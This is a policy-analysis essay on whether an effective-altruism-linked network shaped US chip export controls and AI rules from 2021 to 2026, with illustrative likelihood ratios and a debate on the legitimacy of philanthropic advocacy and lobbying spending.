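Davis relied on longtermists' public statements and careers. Matheny urged Congress in September 2020 to restrict chipmaking equipment together with allies. Khan gave similar testimony to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the NSC a month later. Davis also thought the rule's references to Chinese supercomputers, nuclear weapons and surveillance could have come from a CSET paper.

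Most of this shows only an opportunity for influence. The similar language is weak evidence, because the United States had blocked processors for Chinese military supercomputers in 2015, before CSET existed. Davis also cited Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who joined CSET as a senior fellow in February 2022. The plan was ready by then, and the statements Davis quotes came after the rule. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), which praised the rule's scope and timing, also came after it.

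The later accounts considerably strengthen Davis's case. They show that former CSET staff did more than hold suitable jobs, because the NSC's technology staff set the approach, identified the chokepoints and pushed the plan through the departments. Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. He knew the people involved, having co-written a study for Matheny in 2017, so he is well informed but not entirely detached.

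There is still no evidence that Sullivan or Biden would have decided differently without them. Matheny did claim credit for a later decision, telling RAND staff in October 2023 that their analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. But those analyses came a year after the first rule, and they could have informed the new controls without changing them.

### The case that it would have happened anyway

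In Jacobin, Davis rejected protectionism and hostility to China as the explanation, but a stronger version of it starts with Trump's measures against Huawei and SMIC. The Biden administration kept those measures and could have expanded them. Biden himself wanted to compete hard with China, and the Pentagon had its own reasons for denying China advanced chips.

Sullivan is important to this version because he backed the plan from early on, and Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, called him an architect of the controls. If he already wanted controls when he took office, the former CSET staff were carrying out his policy. If they persuaded him during the campaign or the transition, they influenced it partly through him. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

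Estevez also fits the rival explanation. He had worked in the federal government for more than 36 years, with senior jobs in Pentagon logistics and weapons buying. He said at CNAS that Raimondo chose him partly because he looked at exports from a national-security perspective, and that letting an adversary use American technology "just goes against the grain for me". He did not need a think tank to persuade him of this. But the NSC's technology staff wrote their strategy paper before he took charge, since he announced his review only in July 2022.

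The Wire China says that both parties cheered the controls and that Republicans wanted more. Its main example is a 2023 report in which Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised BIS for putting companies' interests first. This shows that Congress would probably have defended the controls once they existed, but it is much less certain that Congress would have forced a reluctant administration to adopt them in 2022.

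### Weighing the evidence

Likelihood ratios help to separate what the network may have changed. Suppose it consists of Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan, who all came from CSET, and leaves out McGuire and Sullivan. Its direct influence could then mean different things:

- **Whether:** Without the network, the administration would have issued no comparable controls on chips or equipment before it left office in January 2025.
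- **When:** Some controls would have come anyway, but at least six months later.
- **How broad:** Some controls would have come anyway, but they would have been clearly narrower, for example by letting civilian companies in China buy the best AI chips.

The ratios below are guesses for the purpose of illustration. Those above one favour influence.

| Evidence | Whether | When | How broad |
|---|---|---|---|
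| Trump's officials had already restricted Huawei, SMIC and ASML. | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Work on equipment began during the transition, and AI chips were an extension. | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Former CSET staff designed much of the plan. | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Departments agreed on the need for controls but fought over how far to go. | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Taiwan and the H100 help to explain the date. | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
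| Khan had advised selling chips to civilian buyers and acting with allies. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **All six multiplied together** | **0.25** | **1.44** | **3** |
| **Probability of influence, starting from even odds** | **20%** | **59%** | **75%** |
| **Probability of influence, starting from odds of one to four** | **6%** | **26%** | **43%** |

Earlier restrictions like the Trump administration's were quite likely, perhaps 80 per cent, if controls were coming anyway. They were less likely, perhaps 40 per cent, if the government would never have acted without the network, so the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. These restrictions are weak evidence about breadth, because Trump's officials had singled out companies but had also been willing to extend American law to factories abroad.

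Even the sceptics in the dispute between departments accepted some controls, so the administration would probably have issued some without the network. But the sceptics wanted weaker ones, so the strictness of the final rules depended more on who argued for the strict version and how well prepared they were. The dispute also delayed the plan for months, and the delay might have been longer without Chhabra's efforts to get the departments to cooperate.

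China's reaction to Pelosi's visit gave officials an opportunity, but they could use it quickly only because the technology staff had been working on a plan for more than a year. Without that work, the same crisis might have led to another round of blacklisted companies, or to a similar rule in 2023. But the exercises and the H100, which had nothing to do with CSET, also explain a good deal of the timing.

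The most doubtful ratios are those for the people who designed the plan. McGuire and the Pentagon might have produced much the same plan. If so, all the ratios in that row should be one, and the probabilities starting from even odds fall to 11, 32 and 60 per cent. The evidence in that row also comes largely from former officials, who have some reason to emphasise their own side's part in an important decision. The Wire China and the Carnegie Endowment may have interviewed some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent accounts.

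A reader can start from even odds because the people who had proposed controls went on to hold the relevant jobs, or from one to four because think tanks rarely change policy. The choice of starting odds greatly changes the probabilities but not their order. On this evidence, the network is least likely to have determined whether there were controls and most likely to have affected their breadth.

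The 2021 strategy paper would probably be more useful than any further interview. If Sullivan's office had asked for a ban on AI chips before Chhabra's staff proposed one, the ratio for breadth should fall sharply. If early drafts covered only equipment and the technology staff added the chips on their own initiative, the ratio should rise. Officials prepared the controls in relative secrecy to hide their scale from China, so few such documents are public.

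### Did the controls work?

Whether the network shaped the controls is a separate question from whether the controls worked. Davis combines the two in a 2025 essay that blames CSET's alumni for the success of R1, the model DeepSeek released that January. Davis argues that the controls had pushed Chinese researchers to look for more efficient algorithms. By DeepSeek's account, R1 used about a tenth of the compute of its American rivals. Nvidia's shares fell from $144 to $118 within days, so investors who had wrongly bet on compute lost money, while the policy's designers faced no penalty.

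The claim that the controls led Chinese researchers to develop more efficient algorithms rests on what Davis calls a "broad suspicion" among observers. It's plausible, since people who are short of something usually try to use less of it. But efficient algorithms save money for any AI company, so Chinese researchers had reason to develop them even without the controls. Davis would need to show that China's AI industry is stronger than it would have been with both the algorithms and unlimited American chips.

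Some people connected with CSET replied that R1 relied on a limited and dwindling supply of American chips. Davis finds this unconvincing, but the dates give it some support. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall within the new limits, and Chinese companies could buy them legally until BIS banned them in October 2023. R1 appeared only 15 months later, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do after a long and complete ban. Efficient methods also make every chip more useful, so if two companies adopt the same method and one has ten times as many chips, that company still has ten times as much compute for training.

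Officials did not expect immediate results either. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says they designed the controls to weaken China's AI over time. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, found that the controls appeared to have significantly affected China's chip industry. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed.

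*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is more sceptical about the long run. It compares the controls with CoCom, which failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Such systems tend to cover more products over time, which makes them harder to enforce and gives members more reason to defect. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that the new restrictions have limited China's access to advanced equipment. It also reports that China is investing more in its own industry and that American firms are losing market share, and with it revenue they need to develop the next generation of chips.

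The Treasury had predicted that a ban would drive China to build its own chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published in June 2026, disputes that continued sales would have prevented this. It points out that China's leaders identified their dependence on foreign chips as a weakness more than ten years ago, and have tried to keep buying American chips while developing replacements.

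## Policies made with and without the network's access

If access to officials gave the network influence, governments should have acted differently when the network had access than when it did not. This section begins with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 1047 because the advocates' part in both is on record.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He was a senior scientist at RAND and had earlier worked on technology at the NSC and the White House science office. A year later, Senator Ted Cruz told RAND that the order "captures all six", in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The proposals and the order are both public, so anyone can compare them.

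| Alstott's proposal | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips should report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them. | Owners had to report clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Planned identity checks covered only foreign customers. |
| Developers should have to protect models trained with more than, say, 10<sup>26</sup> operations from theft. | Developers above the same threshold had to report how they protected their models. |
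| Independent assessors should test these models, and unsafe ones could be held back. | Developers had to report the results of safety tests. |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems. | The order created an advisory board on AI security but no general safe harbour. |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, should verify their customers. | Officials were to write screening standards, and federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that followed them. |
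| Sellers should screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences. | The same standards would cover this, but the order set no length. |

Cruz was right about most of the subjects but wrong about the substance, because Alstott mainly wanted legal duties and the order mainly called for reports. The order also covered fewer data centres than Alstott proposed. Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach about 10<sup>19</sup>, a tenth of the order's threshold.

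The closest match is the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Alstott described it as several times more than developers had used for any earlier system, so officials cannot simply have taken it from an existing model. But the match doesn't show who chose the figure, because Alstott had worked in the White House and could have heard it from the people drafting the order.

According to Cruz's letter, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order, which contained the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Days before Biden signed the order, Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had said that RAND helped with it.

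Sella Nevo, who ran a small research centre at RAND, complained to VentureBeat about Politico's "conspiratorial tone". He said that RAND had provided analysis to policymakers for decades and that "it is literally what we do". He also pointed out that companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, months before his centre's report on the subject, so the White House cannot have got the idea from that report. But Nevo said the centre had no direct part in the order, so the timing of its report is little help in judging the drafts that Alstott and others reportedly supplied.

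The companies' earlier promises also suggest that the White House would have wanted some safety rules even without RAND. RAND's help more likely affected the thresholds and wording, which would be the kind of subsidy to allies that Hall and Deardorff describe. Drafts of section 4 from before and after RAND's contribution would show whether it did more than that.

Cruz preferred a simpler explanation, that RAND was helping AI companies it had ties to. At the time, Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the seat still tied him to a company that the order regulated. Cruz's other evidence is weaker. In his letter, he calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, although Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of its money.

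### SB 1047 had named sponsors

The AI safety movement's involvement is even better documented for SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that proposes the bill or helps to draft and promote it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Because the movement's organisations put their names to the bill, nobody needs to infer its involvement from grants or past jobs.

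The legislature also published each version of the text. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. In August 2024, after Anthropic had suggested changes, legislators dropped a proposed state agency for advanced AI and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed. A researcher can date these changes and see which ones a particular company requested.

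Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In Betsill and Corell's terms, the sponsors had medium influence, because they put the issue on the agenda and shaped the text but did not get the law. A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The campaign for the first bill may have made the second law possible.

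The evidence of influence on the October 2022 chip controls seems weaker than in these two cases. The main dated proposals are CSET's papers, and the final rule differed from them on sales to civilian buyers and on waiting for allies. No published draft shows who added AI chips to the plan. But Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan worked inside the NSC, so they didn't need to testify in public or submit drafts from outside, and whatever they contributed would be in the NSC's files. The lack of a public record is therefore weaker evidence against their influence than it would be against RAND's.

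### What changed in January 2025

The network lost most of its access to the White House when Biden left office. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's leading AI staff went to universities and think tanks and some joined the AI industry, so Sacks exaggerated when he claimed that they had gone to work for Anthropic.

If the network's policies had depended on its access, they should have weakened or disappeared when it lost that access. Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, but he had promised to do that during the campaign and would probably have done it even if RAND researchers had kept their White House contacts. The chip rules are a better test because Trump himself had started restricting Chinese chipmaking in his first term.

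| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful AI chips for China | Presumption of denial from October 2022 | Licence requirement kept, but case-by-case review for the H200 from January 2026 |
| The weaker H20 chip for China | Legal without a licence | Licence required from April 2025, then granted under a deal that August |
| Chipmaking equipment for China | Tight controls, extended several times | Controls kept, with a new rule for foreign-owned factories in August 2025 |
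| AI chips for most other countries | Limits planned under the AI Diffusion Rule | Limits withdrawn in May 2025 |

### The diffusion rule and a misleading report

The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of Biden's chip policies, divided the world into three groups (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). Close allies could buy freely, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy no advanced chips. Each country in the large middle group could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. A company in one of these countries could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

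Large American cloud providers could exceed the national limits if they qualified for trusted status. They still had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also restricted the export of weights from models trained on the largest clusters.

The Biden administration had based the rule on the belief that more computing power and data would probably lead to major breakthroughs within a decade. The NSC's technology staff had made a similar argument about compute in 2021, so one might expect the rule to depend unusually heavily on people who shared that belief. But it also had more opponents than the China controls. India, Israel and Poland disliked being left out of the favoured group, and Nvidia publicly attacked the rule.

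Policymakers also faced a dilemma, which Michael Horowitz, a Biden official who had worked on the rule, described to The Wire China. Selling more American chips abroad makes it likely that more will reach China through other countries, but tighter restrictions may leave more customers to Chinese suppliers. Sacks attacked the rule in a post in May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced its repeal five days later.

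The Washington Examiner appears to have confused this rule with the controls on China. Its article on Ben Buchanan describes his role in restricting chip exports to China, mentions Anthropic's request that Trump keep the controls, and then says the administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". Most readers would take this to mean the October 2022 controls, but those stayed. Days before the repeal, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported that the administration appeared to be planning to keep the 2022 restrictions and some that Biden added in 2023. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the official announcement of the repeal, which had a title promising to strengthen chip controls.

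By the time the Examiner published its article in April 2026, BIS had relaxed the China controls for the H200 but had not rescinded them. Mistaking this for a repeal matters because a quick repeal of the 2022 controls, after their designers had left, would have been strong evidence that the controls depended on those people.

### From the H20 to the H200

The first big change to the China controls after January 2025 made them stricter. One Trump official told The Wire China that by requiring licences for the H20, the administration had controlled a chip its predecessor had not restricted. Former Biden officials replied that they would eventually have banned it. Trump's officials tightened the rules without former CSET staff in the White House.

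The reversal came in August, with the deal for 15 per cent of the revenue. When Nvidia's finance chief spoke to investors later that month, the government had not yet made the deal a formal rule, but BIS had already approved some licences, so Nvidia could ship some H20s without paying the 15 per cent.

The H200 decision was much more important. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, the chip that Biden's officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022, and more memory. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share of the proceeds, and BIS changed its licensing policy the following month.

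In form, the new policy is closer than the October 2022 rule to what Khan recommended in January 2021, because Khan had wanted to let ordinary Chinese companies buy advanced chips. By 2025 Khan thought differently. Trump had suggested that he might allow a version of Nvidia's B300 with 30 to 50 per cent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim of RAND pointed out that the B300 would beat the H100 even at half its normal performance. Khan told The Wire China that unlimited sales of such a chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for the chip's limits by buying more of them.

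When the Biden administration revised the controls in 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. According to one person The Wire China interviewed, three other agencies and the White House rejected the idea. In 2025 the government again had to decide whether to let Nvidia sell China a deliberately weakened chip, and this time the sale went ahead. These outcomes are what one would expect if the access of former CSET staff mattered, since they had it in 2023 and had lost most of it by 2025.

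### What else changed

Nvidia's access improved as the network's got worse. Nvidia's lobbyists had achieved little under Biden, and China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump directly. That August, Trump called Nvidia's H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this closely resembled what Nvidia had been saying in private.

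The evidence for Nvidia's influence is at least as good as the published evidence that CSET influenced the 2022 rule. Huang had access, Trump seems to have repeated the company's arguments, and the decision went the way Nvidia wanted. But, as with CSET, this could be agreement rather than influence, since Sacks already thought that China should depend on American chips.

The White House also lost much of its ability to judge such questions. A former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, whom he had appointed months earlier to run technology policy at the NSC. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had done much of the work on export controls under Biden, and replaced it with a team for supply chains. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology, and BIS lost at least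 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences.

These cuts make it hard to attribute the change in policy to the network's absence, because they removed Trump's own appointees and career officials as well as the positions that CSET's former staff had held. A White House with no ties to CSET but a strong technology directorate might have blocked sales of the H200.

Trade talks would have put pressure on any administration. In May 2025, after China suspended exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products, the US restricted sales of chip design software to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, when China agreed to resume some supplies. Biden's officials had always insisted that export controls were about national security and not open to negotiation. Once Trump started using the controls as bargaining chips, advice about China's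 military had less influence, whoever gave it.

The network may not have lost all its access either. Career officials can keep their jobs when the president changes, so former CSET staff who had moved to the Commerce Department did not all have to leave. But The Wire China reports that Commerce's leaders sidelined BIS, whose head had limited access to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The leaders also drew up the restrictions on design software without BIS's staff. Anyone from CSET who stayed probably had little part in the decisions on the H20 and H200.

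### Why the China controls survived

Trump's officials kept the main controls, although they did not all share Biden's reasons for them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the most advanced chips should remain controlled. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, proposed new restrictions on components for chipmaking equipment. Dean Ball, one of the plan's main writers, dismissed the military argument for the controls as "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought their real purpose was economic competition.

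This is good evidence that officials can support the controls without help from longtermists. It is weaker evidence of why the controls began, because repealing them would have taken work and angered Congress.

The likelihood ratios for the 2022 case can take account of this. Suppose the controls had a 90 per cent chance of surviving if they would have been adopted without the network, and a 60 per cent chance if they would not have been. If we start from even odds, the earlier evidence gives a 20 per cent chance that there would have been no controls without the network. The controls' survival lowers that chance to about 14 per cent.

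By contrast, the H200 decision is some evidence that the network was responsible for the breadth of the controls, since the administration relaxed the ban on ordinary Chinese buyers after the network lost access. Suppose this relaxation was 60 per cent likely if the network had been responsible for the ban's breadth and 45 per cent likely otherwise. The chance that it was responsible then rises from 75 to 80 per cent. The change is small because Nvidia, the trade talks and the staff cuts could easily have produced the same decision. As before, the percentages are guesses, and the only robust conclusion is that the loss of access in January 2025 should not change anyone's mind very much.

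### The chip bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties tried to take some of these decisions away from the president:

- **The GAIN AI Act**, Senator Jim Banks's bill to put American chip buyers first, passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress left it out of the final version that December.
- **The Chip Security Act**, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, to make smuggling harder.
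- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China in much the same way as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
- **The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still not law in mid-June, when Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, discussed it.

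These bills show that support for strict controls did not depend on the network's access to the White House. But Congress is an imperfect test of policymaking without the network, because Horizon Institute fellows still worked there, including one in Banks's office. Despite support in both parties, Congress failed to impose the restriction in the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia and the White House opposed. If Biden had decided against chip controls in 2022, Congress might not have been able to impose them either.

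### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 an administration that had little sympathy for effective altruism, and would soon attack it by name, imposed one of the strictest controls on AI so far. The events that led to it began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. By early May the administration was moving towards testing advanced models, which Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described to Fortune (2026) as "a 180". Fortune noted that officials talked more about immediate national security threats than about existential danger, which had been a strong focus under Biden.

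Opponents of regulation still had influence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had helped talk Trump out of signing an order on AI in May. But many of Trump's supporters favoured regulation, and on 2 June he signed an order after all. It called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

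Observers disagreed about who had won. The Democratic senator Mark Warner called the order a "course correction" that reused proposals from Biden's 2023 order, according to *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI Lawyer Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that the order showed accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were still in charge.

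Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the reason, as Rozenshtein explains. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's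 "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence immediately, without the usual public consultation. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The method fits chips better than models, because an exported chip leaves the country, while someone who queries Fable receives only an answer and the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain.

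The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). By then OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad release in July.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that companies could no longer treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a critic of Trump, but the James Madison Institute, a free-market group, also warned that government checks could turn into licensing. The administration completed the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article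 for the legal website Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

### Agreement without access

In 2023 Alstott proposed letting the government hold back a model if independent tests found it unsafe. Biden's officials, who had worked with RAND on the order, asked only for test results. Three years later, Trump's officials went much further, although they did not rely on the independent assessment Alstott wanted. On this issue, the government hostile to the network adopted a stronger policy than the one with close ties to it.

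This is the best example so far of people reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. Officials could worry that a model might help someone attack a bank or a power grid without caring about the distant future. The controls that Lutnick's department imposed are hard to explain if, as some critics assume, only longtermists would want them.

Personnel changes may also have helped. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, and that Lutnick was among those taking over. Officials who want restrictions may need weaker opposition more than outside support.

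But officials may have imposed the restrictions to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If punishment was the main motive, officials had not reached the network's conclusion about AI. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make this explanation less convincing, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute. But officials could also have imposed those limits to make the first decision look less selective.

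Trump's officials could reject effective altruism and still use warnings, legal methods and concepts that people close to it had helped to develop. Anthropic, which critics count as part of the network, had publicly warned how dangerous Mythos could be. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks. The diffusion rule had also already treated models as controlled exports, by briefly putting model weights on the control list.

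Timing also limits the comparison with October 2022. In 2026 officials could point to a model that had found real weaknesses in software. Chhabra's staff wrote their strategy in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when the case for restricting AI chips depended much more on forecasts. Officials who acted on a demonstration in 2026 might not have acted on a forecast in 2021 unless someone they trusted had persuaded them to take it seriously.

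## Whether this is ordinary advocacy

If former CSET staff did persuade the White House in 2021 to take forecasts about AI seriously, that would help explain the chip controls, but it would not show that anyone behaved badly. Influence can be real and proper, as when SB 1047's sponsors shaped the bill and put their names to it. It can also be improper without having any effect. A donor who secretly pays an official to issue a rule has bribed that official, even if the official was about to issue the rule anyway.

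Critics who show that the network changed a policy therefore still need to argue that it did so unfairly. If defenders show that officials would have acted anyway, they still haven't shown that the network's methods were acceptable.

### The case for the defence

On the most favourable account, longtermists did what unions, churches, environmental groups and companies have always done in Washington. Donors look for people who already share their cause and help them do more. Jason Matheny, for example, was interested in AI and national security before CSET existed. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying consists of helping allies, so a critic who calls this improper would have to say the same of nearly all advocacy.

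Officials also need the help. In 2021 few people in government knew which chips mattered most for training large models, or which machines China could not replace. Without institutes like CSET, officials would have had to rely more on the companies that sell those chips and machines.

President Biden, not a donor, made the decision to issue the October 2022 rule, which departed from CSET's published advice on important points. Voters who disliked the result could hold him responsible as an elected president.

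Opponents could argue back, and many had more experience at it. Organisations reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Nvidia fought the controls and got much of what it wanted in 2025. The network has also begun to use the same formal channels as its rivals. Matsakis reported that the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist by October 2023.

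### Rob Reich's objection

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, objects to the donor's power, even when the grantees behave well. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, he argues that large-scale philanthropy is often "the conversion of private assets into public influence", in the words of Stanford's page about the book. Unlike a company or a politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose if it does badly, and the people who know its work best are usually hoping for its next grant.

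Taxpayers also help to pay for this power. In an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Reich compares two people who each gave $1,000 to a food bank under 2017 tax rates. If both could deduct the gift from their taxable income, it would cost someone on a median income $850 and someone in the top bracket only $610. The government would cover the rest in lost tax revenue. These subsidies cost the federal government more than $50 billion in 2016. Under American law, companies cannot deduct most lobbying costs, and donors cannot deduct gifts to election campaigns. A grant to a think tank can therefore receive a public subsidy that Nvidia's lobbying does not.

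Reich thinks foundations' lack of accountability can be useful, and he does not want to abolish them. A foundation can pay for risky experiments that may take decades to work, while politicians have to worry about the next election and companies about their next results. Reich's example is Andrew Carnegie, who helped pay for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed too. The towns valued the libraries enough to take over the whole cost.

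This defence suits longtermists unusually well, because voters and companies might neglect a catastrophe that may be decades away and whose victims would mostly be people not yet born. But Reich defends foundations on the condition that they act as a "humble servant" of democratic government and offer their projects for public adoption. Townspeople could use a library before deciding whether to keep paying for it. Officials prepared the October 2022 controls in relative secrecy, so the public could judge them only after they took effect. An elected president did approve the controls, but far fewer people could object in advance than with SB 1047, which went through a legislature.

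Reich also concedes in *Rob Reich Responds* (Reich, 2018) that *Just Giving* does not say in detail how to judge particular donors. He was replying to a historian who had asked how the book's theory would apply to the Koch brothers' funding of free-market research. The book doesn't settle the case of Open Philanthropy either. Open Philanthropy was much more transparent than the foundations Reich criticises, more than 90 per cent of which had no website.

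*Book Review* (2020), a parody on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, applies Reich's complaints to authors, claiming that scholarly books are also an unaccountable, nontransparent and perpetual exercise of power. Its serious point is that almost any freedom gives some people more influence than others. But it leaves out scale, because many people can write a book against chip controls, which officials can ignore, while very few can spend $100 million on an institute whose staff the government later hires.

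The shortage of experts, which defenders cite, makes this worse. If one donor trains or employs many of the people in Washington who understand advanced AI, officials still make the decisions, but they choose mostly among options those people consider sensible. Matsakis made a similar point in 2023, arguing that several new AI institutes disagreed about details but belonged to the same broad ideological tradition, and that lawmakers would need to hear from people outside it. By then Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI.

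Saying that rivals do the same doesn't help much either, since a common practice can still be bad. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes an argument close to Reich's about the AI industry, that a tiny, rich group is drowning out everyone else. It puts Anthropic in that group with OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anyone who accepts this argument has to apply it to large donors on both sides.

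### Comparing the money

Companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). OpenAI's president and some of its investors finance Leading the Future, one of two rival networks of AI super PACs. The other, Public First, wants tighter regulation, and Dario Amodei gave it $1 million.

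POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) give lobbying figures. On elections, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyses FEC records, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) covers Build American AI, the advocacy group that Leading the Future runs.

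| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $7.5 million | July to September 2026 | POGO |
| Lobbying by Meta | $5.9 million | July to September 2026 | Gold |
| Spending by both super PAC networks on primaries | $50.7 million | 2026 | Sledge |
| Spending by Leading the Future on the general election | $7.4 million | Up to 26 October 2026 | Bot Mutiny |
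| Build American AI's fund for campaigns in favour of data centres | $50 million, by its own account | September 2026 | Moore |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET | $101.9 million | Awarded 2019 to 2021, for use over several years | Funders' grant pages |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments on AI safety | More than $1 billion expected | 2026 | Coefficient Giving |

Either side could use these figures to present itself as the underdog. Coefficient's critics could point out that its $1 billion is more than a hundred times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in three months. But much of that money pays for technical research, and American law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying. On the other side, Public First's spending disproves the claim Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made to POGO that "all of the money is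 on the side of no regulation".

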